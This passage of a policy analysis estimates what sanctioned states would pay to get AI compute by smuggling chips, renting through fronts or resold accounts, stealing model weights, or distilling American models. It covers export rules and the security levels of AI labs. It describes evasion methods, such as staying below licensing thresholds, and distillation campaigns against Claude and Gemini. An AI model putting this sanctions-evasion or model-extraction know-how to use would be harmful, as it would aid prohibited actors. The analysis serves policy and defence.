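The resale prices vary much less than the premiums. Chinese buyers seem to have paid about $50,000 per H100 regardless of what the smuggler had paid, so a smuggler who bought cheaply made more money. The price per chip in the $103 million order is uncertain because the chip count is approximate, but the premium doesn't depend on the count.

Electricity adds relatively little to the cost. Each GPU, with its share of the server and cooling, uses about 1.4 kilowatts, which costs 14 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The total is then around $1.60 for each hour the chip runs, or a little over $3 per hour of use if the owner keeps it busy only half the time.

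At these prices, the eight H100s for job A would cost about $400,000, and the three servers needed to hold Kimi K3.1 Pro would cost $1.2 million. Running job B on one of those servers would cost less than $50. The 100,000 H100s for job C would cost $5 billion, compared with $3.4 billion at Nvidia's launch price.

These prices come mostly from 2024 reporting, and chips newer than the H100 may now provide the same computing power for less. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of chips into China between April and July 2025. Epoch AI converts that to about 44,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly $23,000 each, less than half the price of a smuggled H100. The conversion relies on an estimate of which chips were shipped, so the saving could be smaller.

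### Late discovery, lasting supply

Large-scale smuggling leaves invoices, shipping records and messages between brokers, and it involves staff who can testify. The $120 million order was so large that Nvidia personnel insisted on inspecting the site. But investigators often find a scheme only after the chips have gone. Prosecutors charged Sun and the others about 29 months after the Supermicro scheme allegedly began. In December 2025 a Commerce Department officer came to check servers that were supposedly in storage. According to the indictment, the real servers had already gone to China, and Sun had helped to replace them with dummies.

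If smuggling is discovered only after chips have arrived, the brokers suffer most of the consequences. They may go to prison, and the network may stop delivering, but the buyer keeps the chips it already has. Unlike a rented or hijacked server, a smuggled server has no outside owner who can switch it off. Once it is installed in a government building, the main threats to the buyer's supply of computing power are breakdowns and the lack of replacements.

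A smuggled server has no dependable warranty or source of spare parts, which hurts small buyers more than large ones. Suppose 5% of GPUs fail beyond repair each year. A buyer with thousands would lose about 18% over 3.9 years, which would raise the cost from $1.46 to $1.61 per GPU-hour before electricity. A buyer with only eight would have a one-in-three chance of losing at least one during job A. If the model needs the memory of all eight, the whole server would stop until the buyer found another GPU. A spare server would bring the total cost to $800,000, which is still a modest sum for a government.

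### Attempts to close the route

Congress is close to requiring checks on where exported chips end up. On 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but this one had not become law by 5 December. The version of the Act that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad, so that officials can tell whether someone has diverted them.

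The department could choose inspections, statements from the companies or location signals. Location checks can measure how long a message takes to travel. A trusted computer in Singapore sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a signed reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds.

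The chip industry doubts that this would work at scale. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Nvidia lent some support to Foster's account in late November, when it said it would require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits.

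Rehman, who has no legal background, instead criticises the bill as too weak. Location signals are only one option, and the inspections are "periodic" rather than random, so a company could prepare for them. The dummy servers in the Supermicro case illustrate this risk. However, Commerce could impose the requirement before the one-year deadline and choose the stricter mechanism.

Huang made a more basic objection when he told senators that smuggling happens "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". A seller may well lose track of a server after three resales. This difficulty is also the best argument for location checks, which follow the chip and don't depend on resellers being honest. The checks would still do little about chips that have already arrived. Under the quoted text, the mechanism would help officials discover a diversion but wouldn't have to disable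 the chip.

Since 19 November 2026 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to the transit countries of Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Commerce Department chose these countries because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion there, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The rule exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters if the exporter meets reporting requirements. It also restricts the offshore rental of chips to Chinese companies.

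A licence requirement lets officials question the buyer before the chips leave, which might have stopped Company-1 if its lack of storage space had come up. But smugglers can route chips through other countries. India and Vietnam, both on the routes that C4ADS traced, are not among the five, although the rule also restores older requirements for several other groups of countries. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that an existing rule requires a licence when a company headquartered in an arms-embargoed country, such as China, Iran or North Korea, buys chips for an office elsewhere. Such a company can use a foreign front company to avoid the requirement only by hiding that it owns it.

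Checking ownership takes investigators, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, has few for the size of the trade. In June 2025 its budget was $191 million, and the White House had asked Congress for $313 million for the following year. CNAS estimated that smugglers had made about $140 million from three cases, while BIS spent about $55 million a year on export enforcement. CNAS argues that more enforcement would probably pay for itself, because a single large fine could exceed BIS's entire budget.

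Stricter controls can also encourage smuggling. The $1 billion surge in 2025 came while Washington was blocking sales of the H20 to China. Another measure in the defence bill would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Without better enforcement, that ban could push more buyers to the black market.

### What the Chinese market means for poorer buyers

The Chinese totals are a poor basis for estimating how many chips North Korea, Iran or Russia could obtain. China has a huge electronics trade in which to hide shipments, companies that can place orders worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and enough demand to support dozens of competing dealers. A broker who loses one customer there can find another. Selling to Iranian or North Korean agencies brings fewer repeat orders and more legal risk, and banks are more likely to block the payments. These agencies would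 probably pay more than $50,000 per chip and wait longer for delivery.

But those disadvantages matter much less for a small order. Job A needs eight GPUs, about 1/80,000 of the H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's median estimate. Many Chinese sellers told reporters they had dozens of chips a month, and the average shipment in the C4ADS data was worth less than one black-market H100 server. Even at twice the Chinese price, job A would cost a sanctioned buyer only $800,000. Measures that depend on large orders, such as Nvidia's site inspections, would probably miss a purchase this small, but location checks would work equally well on an order of any size.

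China's black market can supply the other three states. Once chips reach a Chinese dealer, they are beyond the reach of American licensing, and the buyer only has to get them out of China. North Korea can bring them across its land border with China, while Russia has also received shipments from India. The UN bans electronics exports to North Korea but not to Russia. The size of the Chinese trade therefore matters to Russia mainly because it indicates how many chips Russia could obtain.

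A medium-sized purchase is harder to judge. At Chinese prices, $50 million would buy 1,000 H100s, which need about 1.4 megawatts. They could complete the 2 million GPU-hours of Kimi K2's main training run in 83 days, or the 7 million of DeepSeek-V4's in about 290 days. Chinese brokers have handled single orders more than twice as large. A state outside China would also need matching network equipment, spare parts and a team able to train the model, and a seizure could set it back a year. Iran or Russia might reasonably spend $50 million on this. Job C would take a hundred such purchases, and the only alleged diversions on that scale are the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, both involving Chinese demand.

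## Can a sanctioned state rent what it cannot buy?

Renting a small amount of computing power is cheap and can take minutes. A sanctioned state that hid behind a company or a broker could probably do job A or job B on rented chips. Chinese firms have rented thousands of restricted chips abroad, mostly without breaking American law. But North Korea, Iran and sanctioned Russian organisations would have to hide their identity throughout the rental, and the provider could cut them off as soon as it discovered who they were.

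### Servers, data centres and accounts

In the simplest arrangement, an intermediary rents whole GPU servers from a cloud company. The hidden customer uses them over the internet, loads whatever model it likes and pays by the hour or the month. The cloud company owns and repairs the machines.

A front company can also buy servers and house them in a data centre abroad, renting only the space and electricity, or lease a large block of servers there for several years. Either arrangement gives the people behind the company more control over the machines, but it takes more money upfront, and the company has to satisfy a landlord, a bank and usually a chip supplier.

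A broker can instead sell access to a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, through an account that someone else opened. The buyer gets the model's answers but not its weights or the chips it runs on. The broker pays the developer for the account or uses free credits, whereas LLMjacking relies on stolen credentials.

### What the rent comes to

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports two measures of the H100's rental price in mid-October 2026. The $2.74 figure comes from actual deals with neoclouds, which are smaller cloud companies that specialise in GPUs. The median advertised rate across 36 listings was almost 30% higher, at $3.53 an hour. A new customer with no track record would probably pay closer to the advertised rate.

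Newer chips cost much more to rent. On 28 November EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B300 at $10.85 per GPU-hour and the slightly older B200 at $9.52. These are implied prices and may not be comparable with the H100 figures. The table prices both jobs on one eight-GPU server. It assumes that a B300 does about 2.5 times as much work as an H100 and that the provider bills for whole hours, so job B is billed as four hours on H100s and two on B300s.

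| Chip | Price per GPU-hour | Job A | Job B |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, actual deals | $2.74 | $192,000 | $88 |
| H100, advertised | $3.53 | $247,000 | $113 |
| B300, implied price | $10.85 | $760,000 | $174 |

The newer chips are a reasonable deal for a team that wants to run Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model needs either three H100 servers, which would cost between $576,000 and $742,000 for the year, or one B300 server, which would cost $760,000.

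A North Korean or Iranian customer would also have to pay an intermediary's fee, for which there is no public price list. The premiums on smuggled chips, 28% and 106% in the two known orders, are a rough guide. An intermediary could charge less than a smuggler because there is no freight to hide, or more because the intermediary's name stays on the account all year, while a smuggler can walk away after delivery. If the fee doubled the rent, job A would cost $384,000 to $495,000 on H100s. Job B's rent is only about $100, and nobody would risk prosecution for a fee that small, so the fee would have to be much larger than the rent and would make up nearly the whole cost.

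Renting is cheaper than buying for about the first two years. Eight smuggled H100s cost around $400,000 at Chinese prices, and at $2.74 per GPU-hour the rent passes the cost of buying and powering them after 2.2 years. That break-even point hardly changes if the smuggler and the intermediary both charge a sanctioned customer double. Renting has a bigger advantage for a single training run, since the customer doesn't pay for years of use it doesn't need. The 2 million GPU-hours of Kimi K2's main run would cost about $5.5 million at the same rate, or $11 million at double the rate, while buying 1,000 smuggled H100s to do the work would cost $50 million.

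### What Chinese firms have rented

Some rentals are large enough for such a run. The Wall Street Journal found that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, had used 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Jakarta, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. An Indonesian company operated the chips, which are equivalent to roughly 5,750 H100s and could complete Kimi K2's main run in about two weeks. INF could not have bought them for use in China, but lawyers considered the arrangement completely legal.

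In another case the Journal reported, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there, and they planned to build a model on them and bring it home. OODA Loop's *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* reports that people in the industry thought smuggling had become harder, which was pushing companies towards renting. Some Chinese firms have also rented inside the United States. According to TweakTown's *Loophole*, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, used Nvidia chips belonging to the American cloud company Oracle, which the rules allowed at the time.

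Chinese-owned companies also supply some of this capacity. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identified two of them, RiCloud AI and Aivres, among Nvidia's customers. RiCloud's parent company is headquartered in Shenzhen, but Nvidia's filings count sales to RiCloud as domestic, according to Faisal's *CBS Investigation* (2026). RiCloud became an official Nvidia partner about ten weeks after incorporating. This year it agreed to a $120 million deal to lease 300 B300 servers to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese company previously known for importing whisky.

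That lease works out to $50,000 per GPU if each server has eight. Spread over one year, it would be $5.71 per GPU-hour, and over three years $1.90, so large customers on long contracts may pay far less than the hourly market price. The lease alone doesn't show that the customer was acting for someone else. It is unusual for a former whisky importer to lease 2,400 AI chips, but companies do change their business.

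Aivres sells servers, including those that INF Tech used in Jakarta. It once shared the name Inspur with its Chinese parent. The US government put the parent on a trade blacklist in March 2023, but the blacklist doesn't cover Aivres. Between April 2024 and February 2026, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia, and the New York Times found that Chinese customers ultimately used the servers, as Asia Times reports. The US government accuses neither RiCloud nor Aivres of wrongdoing, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026).

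RiCloud's parent is listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, and INF Tech could lease under its own name, but Iran or North Korea would need a front company to get any of this capacity. Megaspeed would be the best precedent for a large-scale front if the allegations against it are true, but it too allegedly served Chinese buyers.

The evidence on North Korea concerns what it could do. A report for 38 North, a North Korea research group at the Stimson Center in Washington, warned that the country could lease capacity from cloud companies even though sanctions limit its own AI infrastructure. Kim, who wrote the report, urged those companies to check their customers more strictly, according to hi-tech.ua's *North Korea is likely using artificial intelligence and cloud services*.

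### Closed models at a discount

American AI companies bar users in China, but a large grey market gives them access. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026), published in Lawfare, summarises Zilan Qian's profile of this market for ChinaTalk. Some suppliers open accounts in bulk, and others handle phone verification or take payment through Chinese services. Customers connect through "transfer stations", servers that pass their questions on to the American company and hide where the questions came from. The customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists as well as AI companies.

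Chinese users can pay transfer stations 70% to 90% less than the official price. The stations can charge so little because they collect free sign-up credits and split one subscription between several people. They also sell records of their customers' questions and answers to Chinese model makers, who use them for distillation. Some cheat by passing requests to a cheaper model than the one the customer paid for.

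This trade has a weaker legal basis than INF Tech's lease. It breaks the AI companies' rules on who may use their models, and suppliers sometimes use false identity documents. But a North Korean or Iranian buyer could look like any other customer to a broker in China, particularly if the buyer lived there and paid through a local service. For a few hundred dollars, a team could use a model about three months ahead of the best open one.

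Resold accounts would be a poor choice for secret work. Both the developer and the transfer station can read the questions, and the transfer station may sell them. A hacking team's questions could reveal its targets and tools. The team also couldn't be sure which model had answered, so it might pay for a closed model and get an open one that it could have downloaded. Resold accounts are better suited to translation, general programming and propaganda, where a leak would do less harm.

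### Quick to start and easy to lose

A rented server can be ready almost immediately. Massed Compute's *Rent NVIDIA Cloud GPUs On Demand* advertises GPUs with a one-hour minimum, no contract and a set-up time of about 90 seconds, while a physical server for one customer takes one to three days. A customer could finish job B before anyone looked closely at the account. Providers designed the fast set-up for ordinary customers, and it doesn't prove that their checks are careless.

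The provider has a year to detect Job A from who pays the bill, where the customer connects from and how heavily the chips run. Constant use of eight GPUs looks like the workload of any small AI company, so usage alone would probably not expose the customer. A payment from a suspicious bank or a connection from the wrong country is more likely to do so. The provider can then end the service within minutes, and it still has whatever the customer stored on its machines.

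Those files could include the team's documents, its fine-tuned model and records of its work, and they may be worth more to investigators than the server is to the state. Governments can also take control of rented infrastructure. Uren notes that in mid-2026 the US Justice Department seized cloud infrastructure belonging to the Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate it accuses of money laundering. Encryption partly protects stored files, but it doesn't hide the payments.

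The team could continue job A after losing an account, because an open-weight model is easy to move. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 1.4 terabytes, which takes about three hours to upload at one gigabit per second. If providers closed each account after 13 weeks and the team needed another week to set up a new one, it would lose about 7% of the year. It would pay no rent during the gaps unless it had paid in advance. Finding a new front company each time is harder, because investigators who expose one may trace others through a shared director or bank account.

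A training run on thousands of rented chips is more vulnerable to losing access, because the team then has to find another provider with thousands of connected chips to spare. Few providers have that many, and those that do are likely to examine such a large order.

### Which provider

Large Western cloud providers are the least suitable for a hidden customer because they screen names against sanctions lists, employ compliance staff and would lose a great deal if prosecuted. They also have the most chips, so a state that avoids them gives up much of the world's supply.

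Small providers may have fewer people to check customers, and those outside the United States may see little reason to enforce American sanctions. But they still need Nvidia chips, spare parts and banking, which gives Washington some influence over them. The rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in November 2026 also puts pressure on governments. According to the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter limits on their own chip purchases.

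American rules are weakest over clouds inside China, especially those that use Huawei chips. A Chinese provider could serve a Russian company openly. Serving North Korea would be riskier because of the UN ban on electronics. That ban covers trade in goods, however, and it is less clear whether it applies to a server that never leaves China. The largest Chinese companies also have American interests to protect, such as Alibaba's share listing in New York, but Washington is reluctant to use that leverage. Uren writes that in June 2026 it held back from blacklisting more than 100 Chinese companies to avoid a confrontation with Beijing.

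Chinese cloud providers are short of chips themselves, which is why firms like INF Tech rent abroad. The shortage would hardly affect an order for eight GPUs, but a Russian company that wanted thousands would have to compete with Chinese developers for them. The Chinese government could also see what a foreign customer was doing, or order the provider to stop serving it.

### The rules meant to close the gap

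In January 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would implement a presidential order from January 2021. The bureau doesn't appear to have issued a final rule. Such a rule would make it harder to rent servers under an invented name. But a front company has real registration papers, so the provider would also have to find out who owns it and who uses the servers.

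The November 2026 rule goes further, but it controls the chips, not the rental. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies from countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Exporters and data centres must also check for indirect ownership. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster. The law firm also says the rule contains contestable claims about the legal status of earlier leases, so the lawyers' conclusion about cases like INF Tech's may not be final.

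"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. INF Tech's lease was more than seven times as large. Job A uses about 1% of the threshold, and 750 H100s could complete Kimi K2's main run in 111 days without crossing it. Staying below the threshold does not exempt a rental from the embargoes on Iran and North Korea, but the new licence requirement would do little to expose a small rental by a front company.

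The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate server rentals directly. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that BIS has not treated cloud services as exports, so the bill would add remote access to the activities BIS can license and punish. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee. It was still moving through Congress on 30 July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

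Opponents of the bill fear that compliance work would slow innovation and discourage international partnerships, according to LegiPlex, a service that tracks legislation. Supporters reply that current law lets foreign adversaries use chips they are barred from buying. ARI's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026) made this argument to Senate leaders in February. Some think the bill is too weak. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

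The bill would only let BIS write rules, so the burden would depend on those rules. The November rule offers evidence for both sides. Its high threshold spares small customers, and it exempts the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. But within days of its publication, Nvidia reportedly told Dell and Supermicro to hold server deliveries to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, and one executive complained of having no guidance on how to apply for a licence, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026). BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and could still change the details.

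A more modest bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Two congressmen introduced it in June 2026, and one of them, Josh Gottheimer, said it would give companies the legal clarity to report, according to Prokerala's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). For a rental as small as job A, an employee's suspicion at the provider may be the most likely way to discover the real customer. The bill would make it easier for providers to report that suspicion, but it would not require them to look for misuse.

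## Is stealing a trained model better than stealing the means to make one?

Stealing a finished frontier model is far more efficient than acquiring the chips to train one, because a single file contains the result of the whole training run. But a sanctioned state can download a slightly weaker model for almost nothing, so the theft gains it only the difference in capability. If the stolen model is already on sale to the public, downloadable models close that gap within a few months. No state is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights. Chinese companies have instead copied some of the abilities of American models by collecting the models' answers in bulk.

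### What the file is worth

Job C takes about 350 million GPU-hours. That costs about $560 million on smuggled chips, at $1.60 an hour including electricity, or about $960 million at the October rental price of $2.74. Experiments and abandoned versions would more than double either figure. Stealing the trained model avoids that expense, the 145 days of training, and the much harder problem of getting 100,000 connected chips.

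The American research organisation RAND (2024) explains in *Securing AI Model Weights* that weights are an attractive target because a thief can skip training, which takes chips, data and good methods that are all expensive or hard to find. Running the stolen model takes only chips for inference and knowledge of its architecture, the arrangement of layers that the weights fit into. RAND thinks a thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

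North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations, according to figures RAND cites. The computing used to train one frontier model therefore costs about as much as the country spends on hacking in a year. Stealing the model would probably cost much less, since states reuse tools and infrastructure across operations.

But a sanctioned state would gain much less than $560 million. North Korea, for example, was never going to spend that money on training and can download Kimi K3.1 Pro instead.

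### What the thief still lacks

A stolen model needs as much hardware to run as an open one of the same size. Developers rarely publish the size of their closed models, so the thief might find out only after the theft that the model needs twice as much memory as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Open models usually come with instructions and free software for running them. A thief who steals a closed model may have to write the equivalent, along with any tools that let the model search files or run commands. The thief also doesn't get the developer's later improvements. But the developer has no more control over the stolen copy than over a downloaded open model.

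A state that steals weights also doesn't learn how to build the next model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which extends the earlier work to research methods, notes that this knowledge is spread across source code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Without its own research programme, a state would have to steal again every few months to keep up, risking discovery each time.

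### How long the lead lasts

The benefit of a theft depends on how quickly the state can use the model:

useful lead = months until an open model catches up − months needed to get the stolen model working

The table uses the lags measured in late 2026, about three months in general and six to seven in cybersecurity. It assumes the thief copies the model either on the day of its release or three months before. One month of set-up would suit a team that already has the chips and runs large models every day. Four months allows time to buy servers and write missing software.

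| Stolen model | Months until an open model catches up | Useful lead, one-month set-up | Useful lead, four-month set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, general work | 3 | 2 | None |
| Public, hacking | 6–7 | 5–6 | 2–3 |
| Unreleased, general work | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Unreleased, hacking | 9–10 | 8–9 | 5–6 |

A slow thief who wants a public model for translation or analysis would do better to wait, because an equally good open model would arrive a month before the stolen one worked. A hacking team with chips already installed has much more to gain from stealing a model. Claude Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of GLM-5.3. A state that stole it at the start and spent a month on set-up would have had a rare exploit-writing model for roughly four months.

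The leads could be longer than the table suggests. Open models appear to be eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions, and the gap would widen if Chinese developers stopped publishing. The leads could also be shorter, because a thief who breaks in two months after a model's release has lost two months of the lead.

### How well laboratories protect their weights

Most people describe this kind of security using a scale from RAND's report. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways an attacker could get closer to a model's weights. They divided attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and rated how likely a single operation by each class was to succeed with each method. They also defined five security levels, each meant to stop attackers in the class with the same number.

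| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Even the highest security level, level 5, does not guarantee protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 attempt to set detailed requirements for that level, describes defences that "could plausibly thwart" such operations.

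Because the classes describe operations rather than countries, a routine Iranian intrusion might be no more sophisticated than a criminal one, while a Russian operation with strong backing could belong in one of the top two classes. RAND's ratings are least certain for states, because the experts often disagreed about what states can do, though they largely agreed about weaker groups. They did agree that insiders are a serious risk, which matters because North Korean IT workers have sought jobs at AI companies.

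Anthropic has said fairly openly that it can't yet promise to stop a capable state. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described its new protections for the weights as a defence against non-state attackers. That month it also narrowed the standard behind those protections. The standard had previously left out only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but the new version left out all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised.

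Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends RAND's security level 4 for the industry, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Outside assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic below that. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that both companies were at or just below level 3, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

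Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is reasonable as to the exact rating but hardly affects the conclusion about states. In its own August risk report, Anthropic called its security insufficient for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It classed as "out of scope" both sophisticated insiders and states using chains of previously unknown software flaws, and added that no frontier developer meets the necessary standard. The evidence about OpenAI is weaker because it rests on the newspaper's sources and on Rosen, and Reuters could not verify the report.

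Better protection would also slow the laboratories down. Rosen says they would need to cut systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and limit what employees can see (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). A company that does this alone risks falling behind its competitors. That may be one reason Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require laboratories to do more.

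### What intruders are known to have taken

Criminals have stolen proprietary AI models, but the known victims are not frontier laboratories. In the second quarter of 2026 Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, worked on several extortion cases in which attackers took models, source code and prompts. The victims were technology, healthcare and media companies in North America and Europe, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). One healthcare company lost drug research and a proprietary model to a group that threatened to publish both.

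SecurityBrief reports that a second victim, which generates media with AI, lost source code, prompts and model scripts. Such scripts help to run or train a model but aren't its weights. A healthcare company's model is likely to be small and specialised, so stealing it would do little for a state that wanted a strong general system.

States also want such material. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*, Google saw UNC6508, a Chinese state group, pursue proprietary AI research at academic, medical and military institutions in North America. CTech reports that Google found state-aligned groups and criminals taking proprietary models and research from healthcare, government and media organisations. The year before, in 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group had seen no direct attacks on frontier models by the state hacking groups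 it tracks.

Researchers carried out the best-known intrusion at a frontier laboratory in 2026. In October the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, 2026). Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached some sales, personnel and IT data, including pay details and internal messages. It said they had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). Its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company closed off the access the same day.

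Cathedral's success is better evidence about Anthropic's suppliers than about the security of its weights. A laboratory can keep its weights on systems that are much better protected than those holding its personnel records. But internal messages can help an intruder learn who works on what, and a hostile state would not have told Anthropic what it had found.

Outsiders have also used a restricted model without taking its weights. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to a few contractors at data-labelling companies who had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Fortune (2026) reported that month on a group that had used the model continuously since its release, apparently through one of Anthropic's vendors. A hacking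 team with this kind of access would have had the model's abilities without needing any chips. But Anthropic ended the contractors' access within 90 minutes of learning about it, which it could not have done if they had stolen the weights.

Model weights have leaked before, but no one has shown that any leaked to a state. RAND counts one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites Meta's first Llama model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral that leaked by January 2024. Both leaks seem to have come from people who had been given access by the developer or its customer.

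No state is known to have stolen a model's weights, but that is only weak evidence that none has. SecurityWeek points out that an intruder can copy the file and leave the original unchanged, so the owner may never notice. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The Chinese campaigns to copy models by questioning them are slight evidence against a theft, because a company that had Claude's weights could generate the same answers on its own chips, without thousands of fake accounts. But an intelligence service that had stolen the weights might not share them with commercial developers.

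### Distillation, the substitute

In distillation, a "student" model trains on a "teacher" model's answers to questions. In the simplest version, the student learns to reproduce those answers. The developer can also ask the teacher to explain its reasoning step by step, so that the student can imitate the method as well as the result. Alternatively, the teacher can write practice tasks or grade the student's attempts, so that the student improves by trial and error. AI companies routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, but American developers object when competitors distill their models without permission.

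Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Uren, the company accused Alibaba in June of a larger campaign, which used more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The last column of the table is based on an assumed average of 2,000 tokens per exchange, which could easily be several times too high or too low.

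| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 300 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 7 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 26 billion |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 58 billion |

The Alibaba campaign averaged only about 26 exchanges per account per day, which would not be unusual for one busy programmer. Anthropic says it recognises such campaigns when many accounts send similar questions at once. One network ran more than 20,000 resold accounts at the same time and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

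Google describes a smaller campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, apparently to copy its reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google recognised the attempt as it happened and protected the reasoning. It attributes the distillation it saw in 2025 to private companies and researchers around the world.

A distilled model, or student, is an imitation because it is trained only on the teacher model's answers, without access to its weights. It learns most about the subjects its developer asked about and may do poorly on others. Developers of teacher models also often show users only a summary of the model's reasoning. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) recommends that they also alter the answers they give to suspicious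 accounts. A student trained on altered answers could perform worse, and its developer might not know why.

The student also has to be a capable model already. By the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, training a model with 104 billion active parameters on a further 58 billion tokens takes about 25,000 GPU-hours. That costs roughly $68,000 at the rental price and is about 1/14,000 of job C. Producing the student in the first place takes much more compute, about 2 million GPU-hours for Kimi K2 and 7 million for DeepSeek-V4.

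Anthropic, which supports export controls, says that distillation at scale strengthens the case for them because it requires advanced chips. The compute requirements only partly support this argument. Learning from a fixed set of answers takes little compute, but trial-and-error training takes much more because the student model has to attempt each task many times. A developer that starts with a downloaded model skips the step that requires the most compute.

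### How much do Chinese models owe to it?

Three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, take the strongest position. In September 2026 they named six Chinese companies and called distillation the "core" of the companies' AI strategy, "not merely a supplement". They said that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omitted the value of data obtained from American models. Just Security similarly argues that China's gains in efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone".

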